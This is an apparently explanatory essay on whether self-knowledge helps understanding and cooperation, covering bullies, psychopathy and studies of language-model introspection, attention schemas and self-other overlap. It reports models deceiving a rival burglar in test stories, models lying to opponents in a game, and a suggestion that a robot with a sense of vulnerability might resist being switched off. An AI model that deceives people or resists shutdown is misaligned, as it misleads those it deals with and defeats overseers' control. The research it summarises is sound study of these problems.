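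The two studies may not disagree as much as they appear to. Sutton's team separated ringleaders from followers, but Shakoor's did not. Suppose one bully in four is a ringleader who scores half a standard deviation above average, and the other three are followers who score half a standard deviation below. The average bully would then score a quarter of a standard deviation below average (0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.25), as in Shakoor's study, even though the ringleaders were better than average at reading minds. The comparison groups also differed. Sutton's team reported that ringleaders did better than followers, victims and defenders, but not that they did better than children who stayed out of bullying.

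It also matters who identifies the bullies. Shakoor's team relied on mothers, teachers and the children themselves, and a child who spreads rumours cleverly may escape an adult's notice but not her classmates'. Age may matter too. Monks (2000) found that young bullies were physically strong but had no special skill at mindreading. Small children mostly bully by hitting and grabbing, whereas getting a whole class to shun someone requires a good idea of what the others think. Spending several years in charge of a gang might also make a child better at reading people.

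Poor mindreading may not have caused the bullying in Shakoor's study, either. After the team controlled for IQ and for family problems such as maltreatment, early mindreading still predicted which children would become victims, but no longer predicted which would become bullies. An account of the study from King's College London therefore recommended that efforts to prevent bullying focus on children exposed to poverty and maltreatment. Teaching ringleaders to understand their victims better might even make them more effective at bullying.

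### Psychopathy

Psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse, is the clearest evidence that someone can understand other people without caring about them. In 1996 James Blair and colleagues gave psychopathic and non-psychopathic offenders stories by Francesca Happé in which characters say things they don't literally mean. The psychopathic offenders explained the characters' remarks as well as the others did.

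A test like this shows what people can do when asked, but not what they do unprompted. In 2018 Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers tested 106 men in a high-security prison on a task that measures both. Each man saw a picture of a person in a room with dots on the walls, and had to say how many dots either he himself or the person in the picture could see. Most people are slower to report their own view when the person in the picture sees a different number of dots, as if they can't help noticing what that person sees. The more psychopathic men were slowed less by this difference, but they did about as well as the other men when asked to report what the person in the picture saw.

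Men who were less affected by the other person's view also tended to have more assault charges. Drayton and her colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can take someone else's perspective but don't do so automatically. Another explanation is that the task measures attention rather than mindreading. In 2014 Idalmis Santiesteban, Cecilia Heyes and colleagues replaced the person in the picture with an arrow and found that the arrow slowed people down just as much. Perhaps psychopathic men are better at ignoring anything irrelevant to what they are trying to do, which in everyday life could include the distress of a person they are robbing.

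Emotional responses show a similar pattern. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of one hand caressing, hurting or pushing another away. The team also did similar things to the men's own hands, to find out which brain regions responded to first-hand experience. When the men just watched the films, these regions responded less in the psychopathic group. When the team asked them to feel what the people in the films were feeling, most of the difference between the groups disappeared.

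A 2013 study of prisoners by Jean Decety and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that instruction is enough. Highly psychopathic men had a normal brain response to pictures of injuries when they imagined the injuries were their own, but an abnormal one when they imagined them happening to someone else. This counts against the idea that self-knowledge produces sympathy. The men could use their own pain as a model, which is all that Humphrey's account of understanding requires, but they still responded abnormally to another person's pain.

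A psychopathic man may be able to imagine a stranger's pain for a few minutes in a scanner but have no wish to do it again. This is almost the reverse of alexithymia, in which people may care about others but struggle to identify feelings. Neither brain-imaging study shows that telling psychopathic men to empathise changes how they behave.

### Why manipulative people aren't better mindreaders

In psychology, Machiavellianism is a personality trait that combines cynicism with a willingness to manipulate people. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire that Richard Christie and Florence Geis published in 1970, which asks how much people agree with statements such as "It is wise to flatter important people." People who often manipulate others ought to be good at reading them, so researchers expected high scorers to do well on tests of mindreading.

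Machiavellian people generally aren't better at reading minds. In 2007 Tünde Paal and Tamás Bereczkei found no correlation between adults' Machiavellianism and how well they understood stories about other people's thoughts. Better mindreaders in their study were more cooperative, while Machiavellian people were less so. Later meta-analyses found a weak negative link, contrary to what researchers had expected. In 2019 Chao Miao and colleagues reported that Machiavellian people tended to have lower emotional intelligence. In 2021 Christian Blötner and colleagues reported that they had less empathy, including the kind that involves understanding others rather than sharing their feelings.

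One reason is that the questionnaire measures people's willingness to manipulate others, not their skill at it. A clumsy liar whom nobody trusts can score high, and a very skilful one may choose not to answer honestly. Cynicism could also make people worse at mindreading. Someone who assumes that everyone is as selfish as he is will read ordinary kindness as a trick. This egocentric projection would mislead him most about the people who are easiest to cooperate with.

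Laboratory tests also offer little reward for understanding a fictional character, so manipulative people may not try hard. They do better when money is at stake. In 2007 Manfred Spitzer, Ernst Fehr and colleagues had men divide money with a partner who could punish them in only some rounds. The more Machiavellian a man was, the more he increased his offer when his partner could punish him, and the more he earned overall. He had to predict that a partner would punish a low offer, but he did not need to know much about how the partner felt. Manipulation often requires only a rough idea of what people want and fear, and a lack of scruples about using it.

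### What else cooperation requires

When people want the same thing, understanding each other may be enough for them to cooperate. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs will do it more easily if each can tell when the other is about to stop, though they can often manage with simple rules. In 2006 David Sally and Elisabeth Hill had autistic and non-autistic children play games in which they could cooperate or look after themselves. The autistic children behaved more like the others than Sally and Hill had expected, but had more trouble changing strategy when the game changed.

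It is different when helping is costly. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman c and benefit him by b. She gives his interests a weight w compared with her own, and thinks there is a probability p that he will later do her a favour worth r. She gains by helping, in her own estimation, if

wb + pr > c

If c is 2 and b is 10, she will help without expecting anything back as long as w is more than 0.2. If she doesn't care about him at all, so that w is zero, she will still help if there is an even chance of a favour worth 5 in return, since 0.5 × 5 is more than 2. She can use mindreading to judge how much he needs the help and how likely he is to return it, but it doesn't determine how much she cares about him. If w is negative, because she wants to see him suffer, understanding his needs better will only help her hurt him.

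Experiments on sharing show why we should distinguish concern for others from the hope of getting something back. In 2010 Haruto Takagishi and colleagues had preschool children divide sweets with a partner who could reject the offer, in which case neither child got any. Children who understood false beliefs made more generous offers than those who did not. But in 2015 Jason Cowell and colleagues reported that preschoolers who understood false beliefs shared less when the other child could not reject the offer. The samples were small and the studies differed in other ways, but we would expect these results if some children were using their knowledge of minds to avoid a rejection.

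A person also has to think about the other's point of view without being asked. Someone who could work out that her neighbour is lonely, but never wonders about it, will be no more help to him than someone who can't. If Drayton's and Meffert's teams are right, failing to consider others' points of view unprompted is part of what goes wrong in psychopathy. In ordinary people, this failure may be a matter of attention and habit, and easier to change than how much they care.

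Finally, people can cooperate with some while harming others. A ringleader and her followers may trust one another, keep their promises and share what they take. Better mindreading would help them work together and choose a victim whom nobody will defend.

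## Do language models know themselves from the inside, and does it help them model others?

Recent language models have a little access to their own internal states, but it is unreliable, and nobody has shown that it helps them understand anyone else. When the best models must act without first reasoning in writing, they can track what another player in a game knows, but they usually fail to notice that they might be missing information themselves. Language models seem to have learned about other minds mainly from human writing.

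### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of introspection. Its training text contains many descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so it can produce a plausible one whether or not it is true. Nisbett and Wilson's test for people also works for models. A correct self-description counts as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's. For a model, the observer is another model with the same evidence.

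Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they had not yet given. A model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its answer would be "u", without first writing the answer out. The team trained each model on 30,000 questions like this about its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same kind of facts about the first, and tested both on new sets of prompts.

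Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time after training on it, and further training examples barely helped. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. The team then trained GPT-4o on another model's answers to change its behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although this extra training included no questions about GPT-4o itself.

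Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, working out an answer internally and then reporting one of its properties. This would explain why they failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Self-simulation also falls short of an inner eye because it can predict behavior without revealing the reasons for it. A person who imagines being offered cake may correctly predict that she would take it without learning whether she would do so out of hunger or politeness.

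### A near-twin as the observer

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so GPT-4o might predict Llama poorly even if Llama can't introspect. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made a better comparison by including, among its 21 models, near-twins that shared a design and differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

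They gave the models pairs of similar sentences, only one of which was grammatical. A model's underlying preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ is

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability that the model would produce the sentence. If S₁ is twice as probable as S₂, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The team also asked each model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured its answer. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own Δ better than they match a near-twin's. They did not, and a test on predicting the next word had the same result.

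This test is hard to pass because the models' answers never correlated with any model's probabilities at more than .25. Suppose a model's answers correlate at .25 with its own probabilities, which correlate at .95 with its twin's. Even if the answers depended only on the model's own probabilities, they would correlate with the twin's at about .25 × .95 = .24, and a gap of .01 is easy to miss. But when Song and colleagues accounted for how similar the models were, the models' answers matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected, so there was no hint of an advantage that the test had missed.

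Another negative result concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had suggested that a model introspects, in a minimal sense, if it correctly infers its temperature from a sentence it wrote. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient who learns she has a fever by reading a thermometer that anyone else could read. They found that four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

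However, temperature is a poor test of introspection. The software applies it after the network has computed how probable each word is, so there may be nothing inside the network to observe.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that even without special training, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in fifty experiments. In one task, for example, a model had to predict a particular word of its next answer, and in another, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. But the team deliberately chose tasks on which different models give different answers, and they didn't use near-twins as observers, so their result is open to the same objection as Binder's.

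### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took a more direct approach, changing a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed. The method, called concept injection, has four steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next.
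2. Subtract the average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents dust.
3. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly. If the model had already written about dust, for example, it could have inferred the injection from its own text. With the best injection layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Neither it nor any other publicly released model in the study reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection.

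Lindsey tested two less interesting explanations. Injection might make a model say yes to everything, but it didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions. Or the pattern might push the model to talk about dust, and the model might say "I detect a thought" only as a way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it could mention dust without claiming to detect a thought. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

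Another experiment resembles Williams and Happé's knee-jerk test. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used its earlier internal state.

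This is the best evidence that language models have some privileged access, since nobody who read only the text could have known about the injection. But the models missed most injections. In one trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought, then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked, without explaining the set-up, whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests often reported a thought when nothing had been injected.

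The models may also detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. When Lindsey injected a strong random pattern into Opus 4.1, the model sometimes reported a thought, but the words it named had no obvious connection to one another. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites two papers that also suggest this. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues report that models recognise random noise in their activations, and Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald describe models' introspection as "content-agnostic". Humphrey's inner eye has to identify mental states as well as detect them, for example by distinguishing hunger from jealousy.

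### Controlling and reporting internal states

Lindsey also found that models can change their activations on request. When told to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, they represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models could change their activations without being told what to change. Each model had to repeat the same sentence 50 times and maximise a score based on an undisclosed property of its activations, such as how positive they were. Positivity rose over the session whether the score rewarded it, penalised it or was random. Some comparisons showed an effect of the score, but it was small and inconsistent.

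Models can learn to describe themselves accurately without being trained to do so. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had hidden preferences about five features. Early in training, the model's choices fitted these preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of them did not (0.25). Later, the correlation was 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for descriptions, although the team had trained the model only on choices. Models that described their preferences accurately also used more of the same internal components for choosing and describing than models that did not.

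This is good evidence that a self-report can draw on the same information as the behaviour it describes. It is less clear that the information is about the model itself. Its reports described what Gregor Samsa wants, so one could equally say that the model had learned about a character and could now describe him.

Models have some information about themselves that a reader of their text lacks. They use it unreliably, and the clearest demonstrations depend on special training or on interference with the network. Researchers have yet to show that an ordinary model routinely observes its own states the way Humphrey thought people do.

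### The containers game

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) used a text game to compare how well models track their own knowledge with how well they track other players'. The model plays with a teammate, B, against two opponents, C and D. It reads a story in which players enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. Players outside the room can't see what happens inside. At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of a container, and that a correct answer earns that player's team a point. The model can then pass without a penalty, or give up half a point to ask another player what is in a container or to tell another player what is in one.

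There are four tasks:

- In the self-knowledge task, the model will have to answer. If it has stayed in the room, it should pass. If it has left while others remain inside, it should ask B, who knows what is there now.
- In the teammate-knowledge task, B will have to answer. The model should tell B the contents if someone changed them after B left, and pass if B has been there throughout.
- In the belief task, B has left the room. The model should tell B only if what B believes is now false.
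- In the last task, the model has to help its teammate but not an opponent.

A player who always chooses the same plausible action scores 50% on each task. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, from seven developers, on 26 types of scenario with ten versions of each. Ten people recruited through AI-alignment discussion groups also played, and did well on all four tasks.

Without written reasoning, most older models did little better than chance, while the best recent ones tracked a teammate's knowledge as well as people did. No model was clearly better than chance at the self-knowledge task. The 22 models tested this way averaged 51.9% on self-knowledge and 68.1% on a teammate's knowledge. Ackerman slightly overstates the results in writing that models older than GPT-5 failed every task, since GPT-4o scored 90% on teammate knowledge.

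When they reasoned in writing, the best models were nearly perfect on every task, and several models matched people on self-knowledge. Models that called themselves "I" in their reasoning tended to do better on the self-knowledge task than those that called themselves "you", although some that used "I" very often just kept insisting that they knew the answer. Reasoning also made models more likely to lie to opponents, but the newest models lied less than their predecessors.

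Ackerman ran two controls on models that had done well on at least some tasks. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In the other, models read the original story but answered a direct question, such as whether they knew for certain what was in the box. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers when models did not write out their reasoning. The first two columns cover seven models, and the last covers six.

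| What the model had to judge | Acting on the story | Acting on the list | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| Its teammate's knowledge | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| Its teammate's belief | 64.3 | 97.4 | 99.7 |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 | not tested |

These models evidently understood the rules, since they usually chose well once they had the list, but they struggled to work out what they themselves knew. Other results suggest that some models track what others know. Adding irrelevant events to the stories made little difference, but performance fell when a teammate's belief became false and then true again. A search of about 4.6 trillion words and word fragments of public training text found very few of the game's distinctive phrases, so the models probably hadn't memorised it.

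### What the gap does and doesn't mean

Models recognise a teammate's ignorance more easily than their own. If they learned about other minds by observing their own, as Humphrey-style accounts hold, their own ignorance should be at least as easy to recognise. The result seems to count against such accounts, but the two tasks also differ in several ways unrelated to whose mind is involved.

In the teammate task, the model reads that someone moved the apple after B left. In the self-knowledge task, it reads only that it has left the room, and must account for a possible change that the story never mentions. A fairer comparison would have B leave the room and then the model, so that neither would see what happened next. The list also helped by reminding models that things can happen while they are outside.

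The scoring is also a problem. A model that asks B and then answers correctly gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. A model that passes gains a point with probability p, the chance that the apple is still in the box. Passing is therefore better whenever p is above one half, and a player could reasonably think that it is. Five of the seven models in the table scored exactly 50%, as they would if they always passed. The direct questions avoid this problem, but the models still averaged only 61.5% on them.

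Ackerman found that self-knowledge scores did not correlate with scores on any other task when models played without reasoning. This might mean that self-modelling is a separate ability, but it might also be because so many models scored 50%, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores.

More fundamentally, the game doesn't test introspection. The "you" in the story is a character, and anyone who reads the story can work out what that character knows. A model has to recognize that, like everyone else, it can't see into the room from outside. Ackerman compares this to the two-toy test that only children older than five passed. The task is closer to interpreting oneself than observing oneself, so Carruthers would also have expected models to do better.

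Binder and colleagues came closer to testing whether introspection helps in modeling others. They trained models to predict themselves, then tested whether this made the models better at coordinating with copies of themselves, and found no clear improvement. Humphrey's premise that other minds resemble one's own holds best for an exact copy, so self-knowledge should help most in this case. However, the training covered only simple facts about short answers, which may have been of little use for coordination.

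Models can also struggle to infer beliefs from behaviour. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict opponents in repeated hide-and-seek. The opponents were computer programs, so the team knew what they "believed" about the model's next move. GPT-5.4's estimates of these beliefs had about twice the error of answering "50%" every time. When the team gave it the correct beliefs in a small test, it chose the best move in 96% of decisions, up from 67%. As in the containers game, the model was much better at using information about a mind than at inferring it.

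### Do models project onto people?

Ackerman's study contains a clear example of the curse of knowledge in a language model. When GPT-4o Mini, a small model, was asked what a teammate with a false belief thought was in a container, it was right only 16% of the time, and whenever it was wrong, it gave the container's actual contents. The six stronger models almost never made this mistake.

A model can avoid the mistake without understanding people, who make it themselves, as some adults seemed to in the violin story. To predict their answers, a model has to account for the bias even if it doesn't share it. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot raises this issue in a paper subtitled "Perfect Theory of Mind or Missing Human Biases?", which appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

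Language models seem to overestimate how rational people are in some situations. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues compared models' predictions with a large set of human choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average payoff more often than they did. This could be projection, if the models would choose that way themselves. But people also tend to assume that others choose rationally, and the models' inferences about the reasons for someone's choice closely matched human inferences. The models may therefore have learned this mistaken assumption from human writing.

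In another game, models play as if people were less rational than other AI systems. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone is perfectly rational and knows that the others are too, everyone picks 0. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on this game. For 21 of them, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models.

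A guess of 20 is two thirds of 30, so these models apparently predicted that people would average about 30. That is a sensible estimate, since Kim reports that people's most common guesses are between about 22 and 33. The guess is also evidence against projection, because a model that assumed people think as it does would have guessed the same number against both kinds of opponent.

Kim treats the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but a model could produce it by reading how people play this well-known game. The better test is whether models guess differently when told that the other AI models are "like you". The typical guess did not change, and the average fell by only about one point.

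### Learning about minds from text

Most of this evidence suggests that language models learned about other minds from human text. Ackerman notes that GPT-4 could already solve about three quarters of one set of false-belief tasks in 2024. Two years later, evidence of privileged access in models is still patchy. Early models that solved such tasks could often fail after small changes to a story, as one would expect if they relied on familiar patterns in their training text.

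A language model is a bit like a person blind from birth who learns about sight from other people. Its position is more extreme in one way, because the blind person has felt curiosity and surprise, while the model may have had no experiences at all. Yet it can often predict what someone in a story would feel, because people have described such situations many times.

This shows that a system can learn to model other minds without much of an inner eye of its own. It doesn't show that our ancestors could have done so, because they had no writing to learn from. The people who eventually wrote about hunger and jealousy had felt both. If Humphrey is right that people acquired these concepts by introspection, then a language model still depends on human introspection through the text it learns from.

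## Would a self-aware AI understand and cooperate with people better?

Self-awareness might help an AI system work with others, but there is little reason to expect it to make the system considerate. In a few experiments, small artificial agents worked together better once they had a model of themselves, probably largely because their partners could predict them more easily. Nobody has shown that such a model makes an AI system understand people better or care about them.

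People who expect more from self-aware AI usually reason in three steps:

1. Awareness evolved in humans because it helped them model other minds.
2. A machine with the same kind of awareness would therefore model people well.
3. A machine that modelled people well would treat them well.

### Graziano's warning

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano makes the strongest case for building self-aware AI. He begins with attention, the process by which the brain gives some signals more influence than others. In *The Attention Schema Theory*, Graziano (2017) argues that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, called an attention schema, much as it controls the arm using a simplified model of the body. The model of the body represents where a woman's hand is but not her tendons, and the model of attention likewise leaves out her nerve cells. When she attends to an apple, the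 model of attention represents this only as a mental grasp with no physical properties, which she calls being aware of the apple. The theory explains why she is sure that she has an inner experience, but Graziano stresses that it doesn't explain how anyone could have one.

According to the theory, people also use the attention schema to keep track of others. For example, Frank will eat a sandwich only if he is aware of it, so predicting what he will do requires modeling his attention first. Graziano thinks engineers could already build a machine that attributes awareness to itself and to people, and that it would need this ability in order to deal with people competently. He warns that "our computers are sociopaths" without this ability, which he calls "the root of empathy".

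In a 2023 Wall Street Journal essay quoted by Futurism, Graziano repeated the warning and proposed testing a computer for consciousness by seeing whether it can tell if it is talking to a human or to another computer. But a program could pass by learning how the two kinds of text differ, without modelling anyone's awareness. He still considers conscious AI the safer option, according to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a summary of a later interview. He thinks language models have some pieces of consciousness but lack the stable, automatic self-models that people have. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026) are more impressed by the largest models, which they say can observe and control their own attention.

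Graziano would revise the first step, because he thinks the attention schema first evolved to control attention, perhaps half a billion years ago, and that its social use grew out of that role. If so, a machine could have an attention schema and use it only to manage its own processing.

The comparison with sociopaths also weakens his case. Graziano accepts that human sociopaths are conscious and attribute consciousness to themselves, but he thinks they lack an automatic perception that other people are conscious too. So even on his account, engineers would have to make the machine apply its schema to people as well as to itself. That might not be enough either, since psychopathic prisoners could report what someone else saw when researchers asked them to.

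An article from USC Dornsife argues instead that AI resembles a sociopath because it has no feelings, including concern for others or fear for itself. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has proposed building robots with a sense of their own vulnerability. Such a robot might better understand what harm means to a person. It would also have a reason to protect itself, and might resist people who wanted to switch it off.

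### Agents with an attention schema

In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) built a version of Graziano's attention schema into small neural networks. One part of each network selected which parts of an image to use, and another part learned to predict this selection and could switch some of it off. The team tested this design and four others, including one with attention but no model of it, in games where agents earned rewards together for avoiding ghosts or cleaning a maze. The design with the attention schema did best, but the team described its advantage as marginal and the results as preliminary.

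Higher rewards don't show that the agents modelled each other. An agent that got better at avoiding ghosts would earn more for its team even if it ignored its companions.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested this more directly with a similar design. They trained networks to sort pictures into categories such as golf balls and garbage trucks, and recorded each network's attention as it worked. Other networks then learned to tell real recordings from scrambled ones. The table gives their average accuracy; guessing would score 50%.

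| | Observed network has a schema | Observed network has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Judging network has a schema | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Judging network has no schema | 70.6% | 52.8% |

A schema made the judging network about 10 percentage points more accurate if the observed network also had one, but less than 2 points more accurate if it didn't. Giving the observed network a schema had a much larger effect, raising the judging network's accuracy by 18 to 26 points. Vickram Premakumar and colleagues had reported something similar in 2024. They trained networks to predict their own inner activity and found that the networks became simpler, which can make that activity easier to predict.

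Extra complexity probably doesn't explain the result, because a schema made no clear difference when networks had to learn to sort a new set of pictures. But the way the team recorded attention might explain it. In networks with a schema, they recorded attention after the schema had switched some of it off. This may have left gaps in a pattern that scrambling visibly disturbed, whereas the other networks had no such gaps.

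In the final experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together. On each turn, both chose pixels without knowing the other's choice, then received the same reward:

R = 0.5 × new pixels ÷ (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

A pair that coloured 100 new pixels would earn 50 points with no overlap, but about 18.5 if one pixel overlapped. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, pairs in which only one did earned 1.91, and pairs in which neither did earned 1.76.

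In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner, which had one, remained cautious. If the schema had mainly helped a network predict its partner, the network with the schema should have coloured more. Farrell and colleagues therefore suggest that the schema's largest effect was to make a network more predictable. This helped because the networks shared every reward, so neither could gain by misleading the other. The researchers accept that being predictable is probably a disadvantage in competition.

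These results need independent replication. AE Studio, a company that collaborates with Graziano, helped fund the study, and its *What's Consciousness?* says their collaboration helped inspire his newspaper essay. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) also added an attention schema to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and reports that they handled noise and misleading inputs better. This supports Graziano's claim about controlling attention but not his claim about social skill.

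### Predicting others with one's own machinery

Some engineers have built agents that predict others by running their own decision-making process, which is closer to simulation than an attention schema is. In 2018, Roberta Raileanu and colleagues gave agents a network that chose actions based on the situation and a goal. To predict another player, an agent put that player's situation into its own network, then adjusted the goal until the network's choices matched the player's actions. This helped agents in both cooperative and competitive games, so the benefit did not depend on shared goals.

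The method is limited because it assumes that the players have similar rewards, as Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. An agent could badly misread a player who wanted something the agent had never learned to pursue.

The roboticist Alan Winfield built robots that contain a simulator of themselves and the robots around them. Before moving, each robot simulates several possible actions and their consequences. In one experiment, a second robot stood in for a person, and the first used its simulator to head off the stand-in before it fell into a hole. When two stand-ins were in danger at once, the rescuing robot sometimes wavered between them until both had fallen in.

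Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later showed that an engineer can easily modify an ethical robot of this kind to behave competitively or even aggressively. The modification changes which outcomes the robot prefers, but the robot still needs the same ability to predict a person.

Agents can also cooperate without using themselves as a model. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) gave agents separate representations of their own and their partners' beliefs. The agents inferred their partners' beliefs by watching them. They avoided collisions and duplicated less work than agents that did not model beliefs.

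### Making self and other overlap

Carauleanu and colleagues tried to make models more honest by reducing the difference between how the models represent themselves and how they represent others. They took the idea partly from brain-imaging studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits showed less.

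Their main test was a story in which a language model is trying to steal an expensive object that a burglar called Bob also wants. Bob asks which room it is in, and the model deceives him if it recommends the room with a cheap object. For training, the team wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model had to suggest a room to itself, and in the other, to Bob. They then adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between its internal activations for the two prompts.

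Before training, Mistral 7B, the smallest of the three models, deceived Bob 74% of the time, and the two larger models always did. After training, the rates were 17% for Mistral and 9% and 3% for the larger models. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. In a treasure hunt that was not part of the training, the larger models also stopped deceiving Bob, but Mistral still deceived him more than 99% of the time.

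A model that confused itself with Bob might answer as if he had all the information it had. The team checked for this with a story in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places. After training, two models always gave Bob's view correctly, and the third did so 95% of the time.

The training may have taught something narrower than honesty. A thief choosing a room for himself would pick the one with the valuable object, so making the model treat Bob's case like its own pushes it to send Bob there, which happens to be the honest answer. That answer also helps a burglar, so a lower rate of deception in this story doesn't show that a model would treat people well.

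A second experiment clarifies the difference between honesty and concern. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and earned points when a follower went to the wrong one. The team trained it to have similar activations whether or not the follower was nearby. It then behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, although the reward still favoured deception. But an agent that acts the same way whether or not anyone else is there may have become honest by ignoring its companion, which wouldn't help it notice when the companion needed something.

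*Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method as "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent self and other. Independent tests on newer models, in situations where honesty and helpfulness conflict, would be more informative than further variations on the burglar story.

### When models are told that they face themselves

If recognising another mind as similar made AI systems cooperate, they should cooperate best with copies of themselves. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a public goods game lasting 20 rounds. In each round, two models received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pot. If a model contributed C points and the two together contributed T, it earned

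(10 − C) + 0.8T

A model gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so it earns more by keeping everything, whatever the other player does. But if two copies were certain to make the same choice, each would earn 16 points by contributing everything and only 10 by contributing nothing. A model that knows it is playing against itself could therefore have a good reason to cooperate.

Long and Teplica told models that they were playing against either "another AI agent" or a model with their own name, although the real opponent was always a different model. They instructed the models to put collective welfare first in some runs and to maximise their own payoff in others. They then repeated the experiment with new wording. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when it was told that its opponent had its name. A minus sign means it contributed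 less.

| Model | Both cooperative, first wording | Both selfish, first wording | Both cooperative, new wording | Both selfish, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | 2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the first wording, models instructed to cooperate became less generous towards their supposed selves, and models instructed to be selfish became more generous. With the new wording, most of these differences were much smaller and some reversed. Long and Teplica had also stopped asking the models for their reasoning and stopped reminding them every round whom they were playing, so it is unclear which change mattered. The reminders may have seemed suspicious. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it had received "the SEVENTH reminder" about the rules and its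 opponent.

The pattern changed again when four real copies of the same model played together. When told they were playing against themselves, Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less. Because the effect depends so heavily on the set-up, it is poor evidence that self-recognition makes models either more or less cooperative.

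The models may not have recognised themselves. A model told that its opponent is GPT-4o can't recognise itself unless it knows that it is GPT-4o. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that GPT-4o often didn't know this when used through OpenAI's programming interface. When asked which version of Claude it was, it readily answered Claude 2.0.

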